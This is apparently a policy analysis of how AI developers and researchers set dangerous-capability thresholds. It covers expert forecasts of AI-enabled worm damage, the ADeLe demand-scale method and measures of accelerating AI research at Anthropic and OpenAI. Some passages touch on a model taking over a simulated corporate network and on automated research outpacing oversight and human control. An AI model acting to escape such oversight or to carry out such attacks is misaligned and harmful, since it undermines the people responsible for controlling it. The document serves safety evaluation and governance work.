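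GovAI researchers Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate the risk of a single disaster more directly in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. They focus on worms that destroy or lock up data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions of these attacks could have caused around $100 billion.

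Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to building such a worm is developing an "elite exploit", an attack on widely used software that spreads without any action by the user and gives the attacker extensive control of each computer. The 2017 attacks support this. The US National Security Agency had developed exploits of this kind, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017, and other attackers used them in both worms within two months. Individual hackers regularly launched large worm attacks between 1998 and 2005, before better security made this much harder. If AI made elite exploits easy to develop, Halstead and Righetti expect many people would be willing to use them.

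They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey a panel of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). Between 17 and 21 people answered each round, from July 2025 to January 2026. The panel estimated the risk if AI did not improve any further, and the risk if a study at the end of 2025 found that access to frontier AI allowed 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full-time for three months, to develop an elite exploit. By default, the panel assumed that the models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them.

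The panel's median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage during 2026 was about three times as high in the second situation as in the first. The median estimate of that year's total expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti also built a risk model based on attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the likely damage. In this model, expected damage from the first major worm attack would rise by roughly $1–10 billion a year.

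This is the clearest example so far of the approach that Koessler and colleagues recommend. It connects a specific, testable ability to the probability of a disaster of a specific size. A company that considered a tripling of the risk unacceptable could use the 25% figure as a capability threshold for models with downloadable weights, or set a lower one to leave a margin. But the panel estimated the risk only with and without this ability, so the study can't show whether the risk rises gradually as the share of successful hackers grows or jumps at some point below 25%. It therefore doesn't establish that 25% is the right threshold.

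The estimates are rough. The panel was small, and its members had read an earlier version of the report, so their answers were not independent of its analysis. They broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed considerably about how willing states would be to launch such attacks and how capable mid-level attackers already were. Halstead and Righetti recommend treating the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

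The panel also considered two other release conditions. In one, the company kept the weights private and used safeguards such as refusals and protection against jailbreaks. In the other, trusted defenders got unrestricted access to the model four months before everyone else could download it. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought each policy would reduce the risk, but panel members disagreed widely about how much. Some doubted that four months would be enough to fix the flaws the model found. Others expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, which matches the assumption by Anterola and colleagues that vetting works least well against the most capable groups.

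AI has also advanced faster than the panel expected. The median expert predicted that models would reach the 25% level in 2031, and the median superforecaster predicted 2029. Both groups made their forecasts before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Halstead and Righetti now consider these dates conservative. They think it is hard to rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would already reach that level if anyone could download it without safeguards.

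## Setting the threshold by the cognitive demands of tasks

Estimates of harm depend on whether a model can do tasks that are unsafe to test, such as making a pathogen. An evaluator can still describe such a task, rate how much reasoning, knowledge and other abilities it requires, and compare those ratings with the model's results on harmless questions. The model would reach the threshold once its abilities matched the task's demands. The evaluator would not need to have a novice work with the model or to simulate the whole operation.

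The ADeLe (annotated demand levels) method makes this comparison possible. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) developed it in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* to explain and predict how language models perform in general. They don't propose a threshold for dangerous models, so using ADeLe to set one extends their work.

Zhou and colleagues' complaint about ordinary test scores applies to safety tests too. A score depends on how hard the questions are as well as on how able the model is. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the questions they used to measure its knowledge of natural science. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would bring the score below 40% without any change in the model. A threshold of 60% on such a test would therefore mean little unless everyone used the same questions. Zhou and colleagues also object that safety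 evaluators talk about levels of capability without defining a scale for them.

### Rating the tasks

ADeLe has 18 scales, each with its own written rubric. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding what other people believe or want. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, measure how unusual a task is and how much work it involves. Either can make a task harder without requiring more of any ability. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

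Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+, for very high demand. The rubrics give three examples for every level. These are the levels for logical reasoning, with one example each:

| Level | What the task requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No deduction | Naming the capital of Austria |
| 1 | One obvious step | Working out which day follows Monday |
| 2 | A simple argument from clear premises | Concluding that whales are warm-blooded because all mammals are |
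| 3 | Several linked statements, with simple negations | Combining facts about reptiles, snakes and pets to show that some pets have no fur |
| 4 | A long chain of deductions with conditions | Finding an order for recording seven albums that satisfies five rules |
| 5+ | Nested conditions that interact in subtle ways | Deciding whether a committee vote is valid under rules whose exceptions have their own exceptions |

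A task can be high on one scale and low on another. One example, a problem about cutting a 2,019-sided polygon into pieces along its diagonals, is at level 5+ for logical reasoning but only level 1 for spatial reasoning, because it can be solved without picturing the shape. Zhou and colleagues want a given level to mean a comparable demand on every scale, and they spaced the levels partly by how few people could solve a task at each one.

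Their collection contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned each question a level on each of 18 rubrics, one rubric at a time, which produced about 290,000 ratings. A question's 18 ratings form its demand profile.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 question-and-scale pairs by hand, with three people rating each pair. They discussed pairs on which their ratings differed by two or more levels, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. They then compared the final ratings with GPT-4o's on an index that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for ratings as scattered as random ones. The index averaged 0.86 and was at least 0.75 on every scale. Before their discussion, the human raters' agreement with one another averaged 0.83.

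An index of 0.86 on a six-level scale corresponds to a typical gap of roughly one level between two ratings. A gap of that size is acceptable for describing a large collection of questions, but it could easily decide whether a model crosses a threshold for one dangerous task. Some errors were much larger. The human raters gave a biology question about fertilization a 0 for applied science, while GPT-4o gave it a 4. In a safety test, overrating a task's demands is more dangerous than underrating them, because it makes the task seem further beyond the model's reach.

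The human check was probably least reliable for the hardest questions, some of which the raters said were beyond their expertise. To rate a weapons task, a regulator would need specialists in the field and might also need a different rating model. GPT-4o gave no usable rating for 0.9% of the questions, sometimes because OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged them, and a detailed description of an attack would presumably trigger such filters more often. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that a regulator could run on its own computers, agreed with the human raters almost as well as GPT-4o did, at 0.83.

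### From answers to an ability profile

Once the questions have ratings, the evaluator runs the model on all of them and works out its ability on each scale separately. For logical reasoning at level 3, for example, the evaluator keeps only the questions with a 3 for logical reasoning and no rating above 3 on any other scale. This excludes questions that the model probably failed for some other reason. The evaluator calculates the model's success rate on the remaining questions, does the same at the other levels, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

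success probability = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (demand − ability)))

The parameter k determines how steeply the probability of success falls as demand rises. A model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 for natural science. A model's 18 abilities form its ability profile.

A success rate of 50% is a natural midpoint for a curve, but it may be too high for a safety threshold. An attacker who can retry might be satisfied with 10%. Rearranging the formula gives the demand level at which a model succeeds with probability p:

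demand = ability + ln((1 − p) / p) / k

A model with an ability of 4.3 succeeds 10% of the time at level 6.5 if k is 1, but at about level 5.4 if k is 2. A regulator would need to choose a success rate and look at the whole curve, because two models with the same ability can succeed at harder tasks at very different rates.

ADeLe assesses a model using only that model's results, unlike most methods borrowed from human testing. Methods such as factor analysis look for patterns across a group of models, so their results can change when new models are added. Zhou and colleagues cite two studies, a few months apart, that used the same kind of analysis and found different underlying abilities. With ADeLe, a regulator could keep a threshold at the same level for years while replacing questions that had leaked or become too easy. This may be the best argument for demand scales, because a threshold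 tied to a particular test has to change whenever the test does.

The profiles can also show which abilities limit a model. Among the 15 models in the study, knowledge depended mostly on size, while reasoning training improved logical and quantitative reasoning, even in a model with only 7 billion parameters. A small reasoning model might therefore be able to reason through a dangerous task but lack the specialist knowledge for it. Regulators should worry more about this than the reverse, since an attacker can usually look up missing knowledge more easily than make up for weak reasoning.

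### What benchmarks measure

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether the 20 benchmarks measure what their creators say they do. For each ability that a benchmark claims to measure, they required an average demand of at least 2 and a spread of levels with a standard deviation of at least 1. On every other scale, they required an average below 2. No benchmark met both requirements.

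MedCalcBench, for example, is supposed to test medical calculation, but it met the first requirement only on the attention scale, because the model has to find the relevant figures in a patient's notes. Logic questions from a civil service exam varied more in the knowledge they required than in the logic. The cutoffs are specific to this paper, and the second may be too strict, since it is hard to write an advanced chemistry question that needs no mathematics. But the mismatches are often large enough that somewhat different cutoffs would probably lead to a similar conclusion.

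Unwanted demands can also make a model's results look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the harder half of OlymMATH. People have cited all of these as tests of reasoning, but the amount they require ranges from little in GSM8K to a lot in the harder half of OlymMATH. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easier half of OlymMATH, but the model scored slightly lower on it because its questions also require advanced scientific knowledge.

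Developers could run the same check on their tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose a model fails a test of planning biological experiments. If the questions are hard mainly because they are long or badly organized, the failure is poor evidence that the model can't plan experiments. A demand profile of the test would show this before anyone relied on the result to classify the model as below a threshold.

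### How well the ratings predict success

A threshold of this kind only works if the ratings predict whether a model will succeed at a task it hasn't tried. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models. Each predictor received the 18 ratings for a question, plus the guessing number, and estimated the probability that its model would answer correctly.

They measured accuracy with AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the models that answered more questions correctly.

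| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful numbers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessing only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Question text, read by a fine-tuned language model | about 0.84 | 0.79 | – |
| Question text, as an average of its words | – | 0.74 | – |

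On familiar tasks, the ratings did about as well as an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to make the same predictions from the text, and on new tasks they did slightly better. On entirely new benchmarks, both text-based predictors lost much more accuracy than the ratings did. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of only 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

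Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest result reported in the paper itself is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is a different measure under easier conditions.

The results for new benchmarks matter most for a safety threshold, because a weapons task would be unlike anything in the collection. An AUROC of 0.75 means the predictor ranks a random success above a random failure three times out of four. That would help an evaluator decide which of a hundred dangerous tasks to test first, but it is weak evidence that a model can't do a particular task.

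The advantage over much simpler methods also shrinks on new benchmarks. The single difficulty rating in the table came from asking GPT-4o how difficult each question seemed, from 1 to 5. The full set of ratings beat this by 0.11 on new tasks but only 0.05 on new benchmarks. Six of the ratings did almost as well as all 19. The extra scales may still help to explain failures, but there is little evidence so far that they improve predictions about unfamiliar kinds of task.

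Prediction was also worse for the most capable model. In a second round with DeepSeek-V3's ratings, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.80 for GPT-4o but 0.67 for OpenAI's o1, the highest-scoring of the 15 models. Zhou and colleagues attributed part of the general loss of accuracy to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models.

### An invented threshold

To set a threshold, a regulator could rate the demands of a dangerous task and require safeguards for any model whose ability profile meets those demands. The developer would run its model on the questions once, and the regulator could then compare the resulting profile with the demands of any number of dangerous tasks. A shorter version with 6,179 questions produces similar profiles at about a third of the cost.

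Suppose the task is planning an attack on a water system and only four scales matter. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Scale | Demand of the task | Ability of the model | Success probability on this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | 4 | 5.5 | 82% |
| Logical reasoning | 4 | 5.5 | 82% |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 5 | 88% |
| Identifying relevant information | 5 | 3 | 12% |
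| Average | 4 | 4.75 | 66% |

The last column uses the curve from earlier with k set to 1. The model's ability exceeds the demand by an average of three-quarters of a level, but falls two levels short in identifying relevant information. Whether the model crosses the threshold depends on how the regulator combines the scales.

In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues test a formula that could do this. Leaving out its term for guessing, which is zero for an open-ended task, the formula is:

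score = (average of p^r over the scales)^(1/r)

Here, p is the success probability on each scale, and r determines how much a weak scale counts. When r is 1, the score is the ordinary average. As r falls to 0, the score becomes the geometric mean, which gives low values more influence. When r is a large negative number, the weakest scale decides almost everything. The invented model gets these scores:

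| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average (r = 1) | 66% |
| r = 0.25 | 56% |
| Geometric mean (r = 0) | 51% |
| Weakest scale only | 12% |
| Product of all four probabilities | 7% |

With a threshold of 50%, the model would need safeguards under the first three rules but not the last two. A rating error could also change the scores. If the demand for identifying relevant information were 4 instead of 5, the score on the weakest scale would rise from 12% to 27%.

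Adding irrelevant scales can also change an average. Suppose the regulator adds four scales on which the task makes no demands and the model has an ability of 5. The score for r = 0.25 rises from 56% to 75%, although neither the model nor the task has changed. The formula that Zhou and colleagues tested averages over all 18 scales, so a regulator would probably want to drop the irrelevant ones or give them less weight.

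### Whether strengths make up for weaknesses

Researchers in human testing call two abilities compensatory if more of one can make up for less of the other. Someone who struggles to recognize faces may still recognize a friend by voice. A model might similarly use reasoning to infer a fact it hasn't learned. But strong reasoning doesn't help much if the model has misread the question.

Across Zhou and colleagues' questions, the AUROC was 0.74 for the ordinary average, 0.76 for r = 0.25 and 0.74 for the geometric mean. They conclude that large shortfalls are the most informative part of a profile, but that a rule can give them too much weight. The differences are small, though, and they report no results for the rule that every demand must be met. The best rule for exam-style questions may also differ from the best rule for an attack.

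If a model crosses the threshold only when it meets every demand of a task, a single weakness would exempt it, which makes this the most lenient rule for the developer. The exemption would be reasonable if the weakness reliably stopped an attack, but an attacker may be able to compensate for it. A search engine can supply missing knowledge, and a calculator can do the arithmetic. People can also do part of the work themselves, as they did in the spying campaign that Anthropic found.

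A regulator could instead examine each shortfall and ignore any that an attacker could easily make up. In the invented example, the model can't identify which information matters. If the operation involved only a few such decisions, a knowledgeable user could make them, so the shortfall would protect against a fully automated attack but not against a skilled person working with the model. A user couldn't make thousands of them. The scales help by showing which ability is missing, which a failed test of the whole operation may not do. They don't show who might supply it, so the regulator still has to make assumptions about the attacker.

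Some attacks can be carried out by different routes that require different abilities. Deceiving an employee requires an understanding of other people, while exploiting a software flaw requires technical knowledge, and a single profile that averaged the two would describe neither. The regulator should rate the routes separately and treat the threshold as crossed if the model can manage either one, so someone has to identify the routes in advance.

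### Long tasks done with tools

All the results so far come from short questions with answers that a computer can check. In choosing benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that called for long responses or had several valid answers. They also dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because two grading models didn't confidently agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. The models answered in at most 2,000 tokens, except the reasoning models, which had a limit of about 16,000. In AISI's simulated network attack, by comparison, a model can use 100 million tokens, run commands and respond to what it finds.

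A long task can be hard even when every step is easy. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a question that contains ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. The demand for quantitative reasoning stays the same, but the chance of a mistake grows with each addition, as it does with each step of an attack. A demand profile that showed only the hardest step would not reflect this effect.

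The volume scale captures some of the effect of a task's length. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's project web page, *ADeLe v1.0*, defines volume by the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need for the task. But a curve fitted to exam-style questions probably wouldn't hold for a 20-hour task such as AISI's simulated attack. The time a person needs is also a poor guide to how many chances a model has to fail, because a model can check and repeat its work in ways that an exam question doesn't allow.

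None of ADeLe's 18 scales directly rates tool use or the ability to recover from mistakes, which Irregular found that models often lack. Both matter in long tasks, and the scales for critical thinking and for knowing the limits of one's knowledge cover them only partly. ADeLe also has no scale for the hands-on laboratory skill that the later stages of a biological attack require. A model could therefore meet every demand that ADeLe rates and still fail at a task because it lacks an ability that ADeLe doesn't rate.

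Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that tasks for AI agents may need better automatic grading, and they invite other researchers to add scales for new abilities. In the meantime, evaluators could test how well the present scales apply to such tasks. They could rate each of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, predict from several models' ability profiles where each model would get stuck, and compare the predictions with the actual results. If the predictions were accurate, evaluators would have more reason to trust demand profiles for attacks that nobody can simulate.

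### Models near the top of the scales

The strongest model in the study was a December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, run at its low reasoning setting. Even so, the best models had a success rate well above zero at level 5, the highest level with any questions. Their success curves often crossed 50% above level 5, so the estimates of their abilities on those scales are extrapolations. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have very few good questions at level 5 or above and that the scales will need more levels.

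The size of the problem is easy to see from the formula. Suppose a newer model gets 90% of the level-5 questions right. Its ability is then:

ability = 5 + ln(0.9 / 0.1) / k

The ability is 7.2 if k is 1 and 9.4 if k is 0.5. The evaluator has to estimate k from how much the success rate falls between levels 1 and 5, but the rate may hardly fall at all for such a strong model. The researchers also assume that every model's success rate reaches zero at an imaginary level 20, and give this assumption half the total weight when fitting the curve. The assumption should have little influence on a curve that is already falling steeply by level 5, but it could largely determine the result for a nearly flat one.

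The top category, 5+, causes a similar difficulty for dangerous tasks because it covers everything from level 5 upward. It doesn't distinguish a task that a model with an ability of 5.5 could often do from one far beyond that model. Dangerous tasks that today's models can't do are likely to be rated 5+ on at least one scale, so a threshold using the present scales would be least precise at the levels where a regulator most needs precision.

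Adding more levels would help, and Zhou and colleagues expect it would barely change the estimates for older models. That seems right for models that already fail most level-5 questions, but estimates for the strongest models could change considerably, because real results would replace the extrapolation. Writing and checking questions at levels 6 and 7 may also be difficult, since the human raters already lacked the expertise for some of the existing questions.

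### Use in safety policy

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta still define their biological and cyber thresholds in terms of people, tasks or harm rather than demand scales. Zhou and colleagues mention safety auditing and regulatory review only as possible applications. Their 20 benchmarks include questions about designing molecules and planning chemical syntheses, but none is a test for dangerous abilities, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work on such a test.

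Other researchers have started to build on the scales. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same rubrics in work on measuring propensities, or what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a review by one of the paper's secondary authors, argues that the method could make AI models safer, but warns that the author is probably biased.

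For now, the scales seem better suited to supporting other thresholds than to replacing them. A developer could use the scales to check whether its tests measure the right abilities and to choose which dangerous tasks to simulate first. If a model's profile met the demands of a task that nobody can simulate, the developer would have good reason to add safeguards or investigate further. A shortfall would be much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the ratings can be off by a level, an attacker may be able to supply the abilities the model lacks, and nobody has shown that the predictions hold for long operations.

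## Setting the threshold by the speed of AI progress

Simulated attacks, harm estimates and demand scales all start from a particular dangerous task. Automated AI research is harder to treat this way, because a model that does it well isn't attacking anyone. But the model could help its developer build better models, which would speed up research again, until new dangers arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. OpenAI fears that its oversight practices would then fail to catch new risks, including risks to human control of the AI system.

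Anterola and colleagues think it isn't currently possible to calculate expected harm for automated research as they did for cyberattacks. Automated research could worsen many kinds of harm without directly causing any of them, and there are no past cases from which to estimate the numbers. They propose monitoring whether AI progress speeds up instead.

### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Acceleration is dramatic when two conditions hold:

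- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such contributions, over at least three model generations.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity, so that even greater acceleration seems likely to follow.

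The comparison with the fastest past rate was added recently. The version in force in April 2026 used only the expected rate. The added comparison makes the threshold harder to cross, but it also prevents some false alarms. For example, automated research probably contributed little to the faster gains that came with reasoning models in 2024, but a company with a baseline from earlier years might have declared the threshold crossed.

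Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple the compute they use each year and triple what they get out of each operation, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two years at that rate give 81-fold growth (9 × 9), so the doubled rate is 81-fold growth in one year, rather than the 18-fold growth that comes from doubling a single year's result.

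Doubling the pace of progress also takes much more than doubling what each researcher gets done. Version 3.0 of the policy could be read as meaning either, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how much the two differ. If training compute still triples each year, efficiency has to improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold, which means fitting three years of ordinary efficiency gains into one. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so extra labor has diminishing returns. In Cotra's simple model, labor and compute for experiments matter equally, and labor has to grow by the square of the threefold speed-up in efficiency gains, or ninefold. Cotra's own estimate is four- to ninefold at the start, rising to perhaps tenfold as the easier ideas run out.

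The same model shows why productivity figures can overstate how much AI progress has sped up. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code is no wordier or worse than before. Others at METR disagree. In the model, doubling output would make efficiency improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

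### OpenAI's test and the common version

OpenAI has a Critical threshold for models that can fully automate AI research. One of its two signs would be a superhuman research-scientist agent. The other would be a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such an improvement took about 20 weeks in 2024. Google DeepMind's threshold also concerns acceleration, but under the September 2025 wording, progress only has to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

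In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a common version of the threshold for all three companies. A model crosses it by causing AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from benchmarks of varying difficulty into one score. They then fit a straight line to a company's past scores. The slope of the line, in points per year, is the trend. The line has to cover a fixed period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone, because a trend that included recent models would rise along with any acceleration and might never show a break. To look for a break, an evaluator compares the company's newest frontier model with an earlier one:

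current rate = (new score − earlier score) / time between the two releases

The company has crossed the threshold if this rate is at least five times the trend and the releases are at least three months apart. If the previous model is too recent, the evaluator goes back to the one before it.

Anterola and colleagues apply this test to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scored 161 in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days earlier, so they measure progress from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days before Mythos Preview and scored 145. That gives a rate of 43.6 points a year. They take the trend from the slope between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 16.4 points a year. The ratio is about 2.7, well below the threshold of five. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross that threshold.

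### A year of extra progress

Anterola and colleagues chose five times the trend for three months partly because it matches Anthropic's test in one respect. If progress normally runs at a pace of 1, the progress beyond the trend is:

extra progress = (pace − 1) × duration

Twice the baseline pace for 12 months gives 12 months of extra progress (1 × 12). Five times the baseline pace for three months also gives 12 (4 × 3). The two amounts are equal whether capabilities grow linearly or exponentially, as long as the two companies' baselines are equal and OpenAI's "several months" means three.

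The two thresholds can still give opposite answers, because the common version also requires a minimum pace:

| Pace | Duration | Total progress at the old pace | Extra progress | Crosses the common version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | No |
| 5× | 3 months | 15 months | 12 months | Yes |
| 2× | 36 months | 72 months | 36 months | No |
| 4× | 12 months | 48 months | 36 months | No |

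A company could make progress at four times the old pace for a year, end up three years ahead of the trend, and still not cross a fivefold threshold. In Cotra's model, doubling the pace of overall progress takes nine times as much research labor, while a fivefold pace takes 81 times as much. The model may not hold at a fivefold pace, but the difference in labor is too large to call the two thresholds equivalent in general.

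Anterola and colleagues intend the fivefold version as a minimum that every company could accept, with stricter thresholds allowed on top. This is a reasonable way to get agreement, but a sustained doubling, which Anthropic treats as dramatic, would not reach the minimum.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The first serious outside attempt to measure this kind of acceleration came in November. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

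The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes values above and below Anthropic's threshold. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

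None of these estimates is close to five. A year that averaged 1.9 times the old pace could include three months at five times that pace only if progress in the other nine months was slower than before. Anthropic could therefore meet its own test while falling far short of the common version.

The result also depends on models that outsiders can't see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. An evaluator who used release dates and public scores, as Anterola and colleagues did, might have missed the acceleration or found it later.

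Progress can also appear to slow once a model gets nearly everything on a benchmark right, because a better model can't score much higher. A combined index avoids this only while some of its benchmarks are still hard, so someone has to keep adding new ones. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the slope of the ECI depends little on which benchmarks it includes, but they would want to check this again after each addition. A small token budget can also distort the measured rate by hiding some of the newer models' progress.

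Harder benchmarks would still leave out work that is difficult to score. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the acceleration extends to messier work.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

A company could double its rate of progress by hiring more people or buying more chips. The resulting models might be just as dangerous as those produced by automated research, and Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress may call for more safeguards whatever its cause. The cause matters more for predicting whether the acceleration will continue. Acceleration from a large purchase of chips may fade when purchases slow down, whereas automated research could produce better AI that speeds up research further.

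METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica, the METR researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted it. METR disclosed in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors.

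Training compute is also only part of what a developer uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looks at the compute for experiments and uses this model:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies the labor, the company has a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion, so that the extra ideas don't have to wait to be tested. Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra compute separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The model helps explain why, since labor accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale when both inputs grow by the same factor, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

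But if the company bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is arguably responsible for that part as well. The split depends on how one assigns credit, which more data wouldn't settle. Anthropic's wording requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be "plausible", so even Tadepalli's lower share might be enough. Two evaluators could disagree about what "substantially" means here, just as they could about how much help to a novice is "significant".

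Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks are also rising unusually fast, and whether compute for training or experiments has departed from its trend. Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a survey with too few people and overly coarse questions, and noted that earlier research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic staff now informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from internal models, close to Cotra's tenfold estimate, but the same doubts apply.

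OpenAI's public figures don't resolve the question for its own threshold. In September, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported the company's claim that AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers work. Even if this quadrupled OpenAI's research labor, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast as before under Cotra's model.

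### A late signal

A break in the trend can be observed only after progress has sped up. Anterola and colleagues point out that developers achieve a new model's gains before that model is available to help with research, so the next gains may come faster still. A company that progresses at double speed for twelve months, or at five times the speed for three months, will be a full year ahead of the old trend before anyone can confirm the speedup from observations alone. Cotra expects acceleration to compound by default, and a naive extrapolation would then bring superintelligence within a year. That forecast is very uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, a test that needs a year of data is too slow.

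Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" offers a way around this, and the company has now used it. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had crossed its dramatic-acceleration threshold.

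On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, basing its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner sees no contradiction, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. Still, an expectation gives earlier warning only if the people who hold it are willing to act on it, and outsiders can't check it against a test score.

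The consequences of crossing the threshold also differ between companies. OpenAI would apply its rule on halting development of Critical models. Anthropic plans to keep detailed logs of its critical development work, use AI to search them for threats, pursue ambitious security research and publish externally reviewed risk reports. It recommends that developers at this level also protect their models against the most capable states, but it does not commit to meeting that standard regardless of what its competitors do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on September 12 for the whole industry to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was still measuring the company's acceleration at the time.

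## Whether test results and risk estimates match harm in the world

Most of these thresholds rely on scores from controlled tests, which don't measure how many people are hurt or how much money is lost. Supporters of task tests argue that an evaluator can at least watch a model complete a simulated attack, whereas an estimate in dollars depends on guesses. Supporters of risk models reply that a simulated attack has no victims, so someone has to estimate how much harm the result implies for real people, and should do so openly. Evidence from outside the tests could help settle this disagreement, and some now exists for cyberattacks but very little for biology.

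### How a range differs from a real network

After Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated corporate network, AISI judged that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

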